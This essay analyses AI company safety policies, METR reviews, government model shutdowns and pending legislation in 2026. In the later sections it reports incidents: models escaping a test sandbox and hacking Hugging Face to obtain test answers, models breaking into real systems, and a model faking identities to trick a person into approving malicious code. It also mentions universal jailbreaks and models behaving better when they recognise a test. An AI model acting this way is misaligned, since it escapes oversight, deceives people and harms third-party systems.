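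Anthropic has had more trouble with the threshold for AI-accelerated research. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers couldn't tell whether that meant doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified the rate of progress. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and fitting two such years into one would make it 81-fold. In July the company revised the threshold again, acknowledging that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". It is now enough for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling, as long as automation is plausibly a substantial cause and further acceleration looks likely. Models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would also cross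 the threshold.

METR, the non-profit that introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies, then examined Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 with access to confidential material. In October it reviewed the section on misalignment, the danger that models pursue goals nobody intended. Its best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

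METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The same day, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In the full analysis, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

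*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had argued in September that METR was too close to Anthropic to be a real check on it. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke METR's access. METR's willingness to disagree in public counts against the worry about social ties. The redactions are closer to the worry about access, because Anthropic controlled what METR could show everyone else.

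Five days after METR's findings, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, contained the opposite conclusion about that model, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the filing concerned the company's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

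The declaration is reasonable evidence for Karnofsky's argument about honesty. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to confirm that its models were well short of the next threshold, and an uncertain assessment might not have been enough. In that case, without security against theft by states, it would have faced a halt. When less was at stake, it was apparently more willing to say that it had crossed the threshold. But METR thought Anthropic might have crossed it by July, and Anthropic made the admission in a document where misleading investors is illegal. That gives some support to Hashim's preference for binding rules.

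Even under the weaker policy, meeting the threshold means that Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model above it. Anthropic's remaining promise to pause applies if the company "will imminently develop" such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic seems to have met the first condition, but because OpenAI has rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, Anthropic could easily conclude that it has no such evidence about competitors.

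In April, Mowshowitz promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever took an extended pause that put it at a real disadvantage. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Whether this proves him wrong depends on how long the pause lasts. The RSP lets Anthropic end it at any time unless the company decides that it is clearly in the lead.

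## Companies as judges of their own models

Each of the five companies decides for itself whether a model is safe to release, just as Anthropic alone decides when its pause ends. In July 2025 Hashim worried about this arrangement but credited OpenAI with using it responsibly. Nine months later he argued that no developer should have the final say over its own models.

### From ChatGPT Agent to GPT-5.5

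ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, could use a computer to carry out tasks such as planning a holiday. It was the first release for which OpenAI applied its High safeguards in biology and chemistry. The company applied them as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

A company in a hurry could have used the same test results to justify a lower rating. Transformer reported that Agent got four out of ten questions right on one biology test, compared with 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. On several other tests, Agent did about as well as o3. Experts thought it could help users substantially, especially those who already had laboratory experience, but OpenAI's threshold is about people who have little.

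Hashim praised OpenAI's precautions, which included closer screening of all prompts about biology. He was more enthusiastic about the British government's institute, AISI. Its testers got early access and found seven universal attacks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI patched all seven before the release. As far as Hashim knew, no government body had directly made a model safer before. He still disliked having to rely on "the good graces of AI companies".

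His tone was different in the lead item of Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (April 2026). AISI had found GPT-5.5 to be the world's most capable model on individual cybersecurity tasks. In a simulation, it could complete a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic had not released Mythos, a model of similar ability, to the public. OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to everyone, relying on its safeguards to refuse dangerous requests except from people it had vetted.

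AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. But AISI could not properly test that version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account. Hashim compared the company to a student "grading its own homework".

Hashim thought that neither OpenAI, nor Anthropic, nor any other frontier developer should decide whether its own model was safe to release. He did not claim that OpenAI's model was dangerous. "GPT-5.5 might be totally safe to release," he wrote, then added that it might not be. The new safeguards might hold, and OpenAI could also catch abuse by monitoring requests and banning accounts.

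Hashim's verdicts on the two cases differ more than the cases themselves do. Both times, AISI found ways past the safeguards and OpenAI reported that it had fixed them. In 2025, Hashim did not mention whether AISI had checked the seven patches. The main difference was that the stakes had risen. He allowed that trusting a company's word may have been acceptable in 2023, but not once models posed real risks to national security. A stricter standard is reasonable on that ground, since a mistake about a more capable model does more damage.

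Hashim complains both that AISI could not verify the fix and that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to AISI anyway. OpenAI could have addressed the first complaint by giving AISI more time with the final version before release, but only a law could address the second.

### A rule with two readings

A company that judges its own models also interprets its own rules. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, read the framework as requiring safeguards for any such model against both misuse by people and the model acting in ways its developer did not intend. It accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the second kind of safeguard, and therefore of breaking California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their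 published frameworks.

OpenAI, however, read the same text as requiring the second kind of safeguard only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and it did not think that GPT-5.3-Codex could. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous but maintained that it had complied with the law.

The ambiguity may well have been an honest mistake. OpenAI wrote the framework before it had any model with this rating, and rules often turn out to be unclear the first time anyone applies them. But OpenAI itself chose between the readings, then judged whether the model met the condition that its reading added. SB 53 doesn't help much, because a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one. The Midas Project made the accusation, and Hashim did not use it in his article on GPT-5.5 two months later, although it would have strengthened his case.

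### Security and the Hugging Face hack

In August 2026 Hashim extended his criticism to how companies protect their systems, in Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race*. Researchers had described a security flaw at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that could expose their models' full reasoning, which the companies try to hide. Competitors can train their own models on such material, a practice called distillation. The researchers had some evidence, which they called inconclusive, that Chinese companies had done this. Hashim was most troubled that the companies had known about the flaw since May and, by his account, had done nothing.

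Hashim blamed the pace of AI development and the pressure to keep up with competitors. He cited Anthropic's Karnofsky, who had said that preventing states from stealing model weights would take "extreme" measures that seemed incompatible, in the near term, with being a "high-velocity AI development company". Hashim agreed that the tradeoff was real but thought the companies had favoured speed too much.

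His other main example was the Hugging Face hack, which came to light in July. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model when the models escaped from the test environment. They spent a weekend breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI had not noticed the attack. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI learned of it a week after it happened, then paused training new models for two weeks to improve its monitoring and better isolate its tests.

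A rule about releases would not have prevented this, because the harm happened during testing. After further tests, OpenAI concluded that its customer safeguards would have stopped the attack. Companies have a good reason to switch off such safeguards when they measure dangerous abilities, since they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. But switching them off makes isolation and monitoring much more important, and OpenAI's were inadequate.

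Hashim discussed later incidents in Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, had mistakenly given models from OpenAI and Anthropic internet access, and the models had broken into real systems. In all the cases he described, people took at least several days to notice, and sometimes months. He wanted, at a minimum, better monitoring and ways to shut models down during tests. He also argued that better testing would not be enough, because models with internet access would have the same opportunities to misbehave after release, and their training had not reliably stopped them from doing so.

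One of these incidents complicates his explanation. AISI had deliberately given models internet access, and one of them invented identities to trick a real person into approving malicious code. AISI acknowledged that its controls had not been fine-grained enough. It had focused on harder tests instead because models were improving so quickly. AISI has no products to sell, so competition for customers can't be the whole cause. The pace of development also seems to strain government testers, which is a problem for anyone who wants to give them a larger role.

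The evidence about competition is stronger for OpenAI. Transformer noted in the same briefing that current and former employees told Wired that pressure to ship products made it hard to prioritize safety and security enough.

### OpenAI delays Astra

That August, OpenAI also did what Hashim doubted companies would do. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, a conclusion it had come to only the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and delayed the release. It also held back some large training runs for future versions, and restarted the main one on 28 August.

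On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged that its safeguards were now sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI based its judgment on two dangers: that people would misuse Astra, and that Astra would take harmful actions nobody had authorised. It reported these results:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
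|---|---|---|
| Requests refused when testers tried to get forbidden help with hacking | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tests in which the model tried to attack nearby security systems instead of doing its task | 56% | 0% |

In the first test, Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve, so much depends on the separate filters around the model. OpenAI also limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. In the second test, OpenAI ran the models without their cybersecurity safeguards on some of the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face hack. Astra's perfect score is encouraging, but a model might behave better if it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses this problem and includes evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research. Outside the tests, OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and automatically stops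 activity that looks unauthorised.

OpenAI gave up time and some training progress because its own policy required stronger safeguards. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had recently joined the company, called the decisions right despite the sacrifice. They are good evidence against Hashim's claim in February that voluntary commitments "simply won't work". The evidence would be stronger if the delay had been longer or had not come just after a hack that put OpenAI under heavy political pressure.

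The delay weakens Hashim's argument from April much less. He had argued that companies should not make these decisions, which can be true even if they sometimes make them well. OpenAI still set the standard for Astra and decided that Astra met it. Hashim's article that August did not discuss the delay, although news items in the same briefing reported it.

### What Hashim wants from the law

In October 2025, Hashim had described the federal law he wanted in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. Senator Ted Cruz and the AI industry were pushing for preemption, a federal law that would override state AI laws. Ball, who was not yet at OpenAI, and the policy writer Anton Leicht had urged safety advocates to accept broad preemption in return for federal rules on frontier AI. They argued that the advocates' position would only weaken, partly because the industry was funding political campaigns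 and partly because other worries about AI would crowd out theirs.

Hashim called this "a terrible idea". He doubted that a broad deal could get the 60 Senate votes it would probably need, since every exemption added to win over Democrats would lose Republicans. He also thought safety advocates would regret abandoning their allies on issues such as child protection and jobs, because they would need those allies in later fights.

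He suggested a narrower trade. Congress would require transparency about frontier safety, formally authorize the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in law, and "perhaps" set up a system for testing and evaluating models. In return, states would lose the power to make their own rules, but only on those issues.

Hashim's earlier proposal would have given outsiders more information and made CAISI's position more secure, but it would not necessarily have given anyone the power to stop a release. His view by April 2026, that no developer should decide, seemed to require that power and so went well beyond the proposal. He had not yet explained who should hold the power or what standard they should apply. Two months later, the Trump administration showed what could go wrong.

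### The government pulls Fable

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive that this was the aim, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

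The trigger was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable to reveal flaws in some software. CAISI had reportedly tested Fable before its release, and nobody had told Anthropic to stop. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could produce similar results. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, as Fortune (2026) reported.

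Hashim responded in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that the government had in effect created a licensing system, which many safety advocates had long wanted. He accepted the basic principle, writing that truly dangerous models "probably do need government oversight" because private companies should not decide what risks society has to bear. He agreed with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

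But Hashim called this version an "arbitrary, post-hoc system". The government had followed no formal testing process and had no agreed threshold for what made a model too dangerous. It had used export controls for a purpose they were not designed for, and acted only after customers had come to depend on the models. Because the administration was already feuding with Anthropic, nobody could tell whether it was worried about safety or wanted to hurt the company. In *Government control of AI has begun*, he made a related point, warning Trump's supporters that they would like the White House's power over AI releases much less under a Democratic president.

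These objections suggest Hashim would accept a power that Congress creates, with published thresholds and tests before release. The threshold would be the hardest part to set. Hashim had treated a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 as a reason to doubt OpenAI's decision, and the government treated a seemingly narrower one as a reason to shut Fable down. Anthropic is probably right that almost no model would pass if any jailbreak were enough to block it, but allowing some jailbreaks would require someone to decide which are acceptable.

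A week later, Hashim was more hopeful in Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*. Anthropic and the White House were reportedly working on a way to grade jailbreaks by how far they defeated the safeguards, what abilities they exposed and what practical consequences they had. That would supply part of the missing threshold. He wanted CAISI involved because he considered it the part of government that understood AI best. The government let the models return after about three weeks.

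Blocking a model also has drawbacks that Hashim says little about in his articles on Fable. A group of cybersecurity experts led by Alex Stamos, formerly Meta's chief security officer, argued that the shutdown hurt defenders more than attackers. Mark Zuckerberg later warned that America could lose its lead if releases were delayed by even a month. A testing system with clear rules would reduce the disruption, but it would still sometimes hold back a safe and useful model.

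### Bills and loopholes

Congress has considered a proposal fairly close to Hashim's. On 4 June, a week before the Fable order, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft law combining transparency, audits and preemption, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) summarises. More than 200 state lawmakers opposed its preemption provision. Obernolte and Trahan later introduced part of the draft as a bill that would require large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

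Audits would let outsiders check a company's claims, but the company could still make the final decision. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* describes a stronger federal power, under which the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No one else in the government, including the president, could do so. This would answer Hashim's complaint about the lack of a proper legal basis, and it would cover internal use, where the Hugging Face hack happened. But it is an emergency power and would not require a model to pass any test before release.

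The White House had a voluntary framework that reportedly did not require safety tests before companies used models internally. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* criticized the administration for keeping the framework secret. *Think people hate AI now?* (Jackson, Ford and Irwin, 2026) reported that a draft executive order on self-regulation by frontier developers had stalled by late August.

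Hashim wrote that the state laws were full of loopholes. Auton AI News' *Anthropic IPO Reaches $1.5T Valuation* (2026) reported in November that California had nevertheless sued OpenAI because of 80 incidents involving AI agents that the company had not disclosed.
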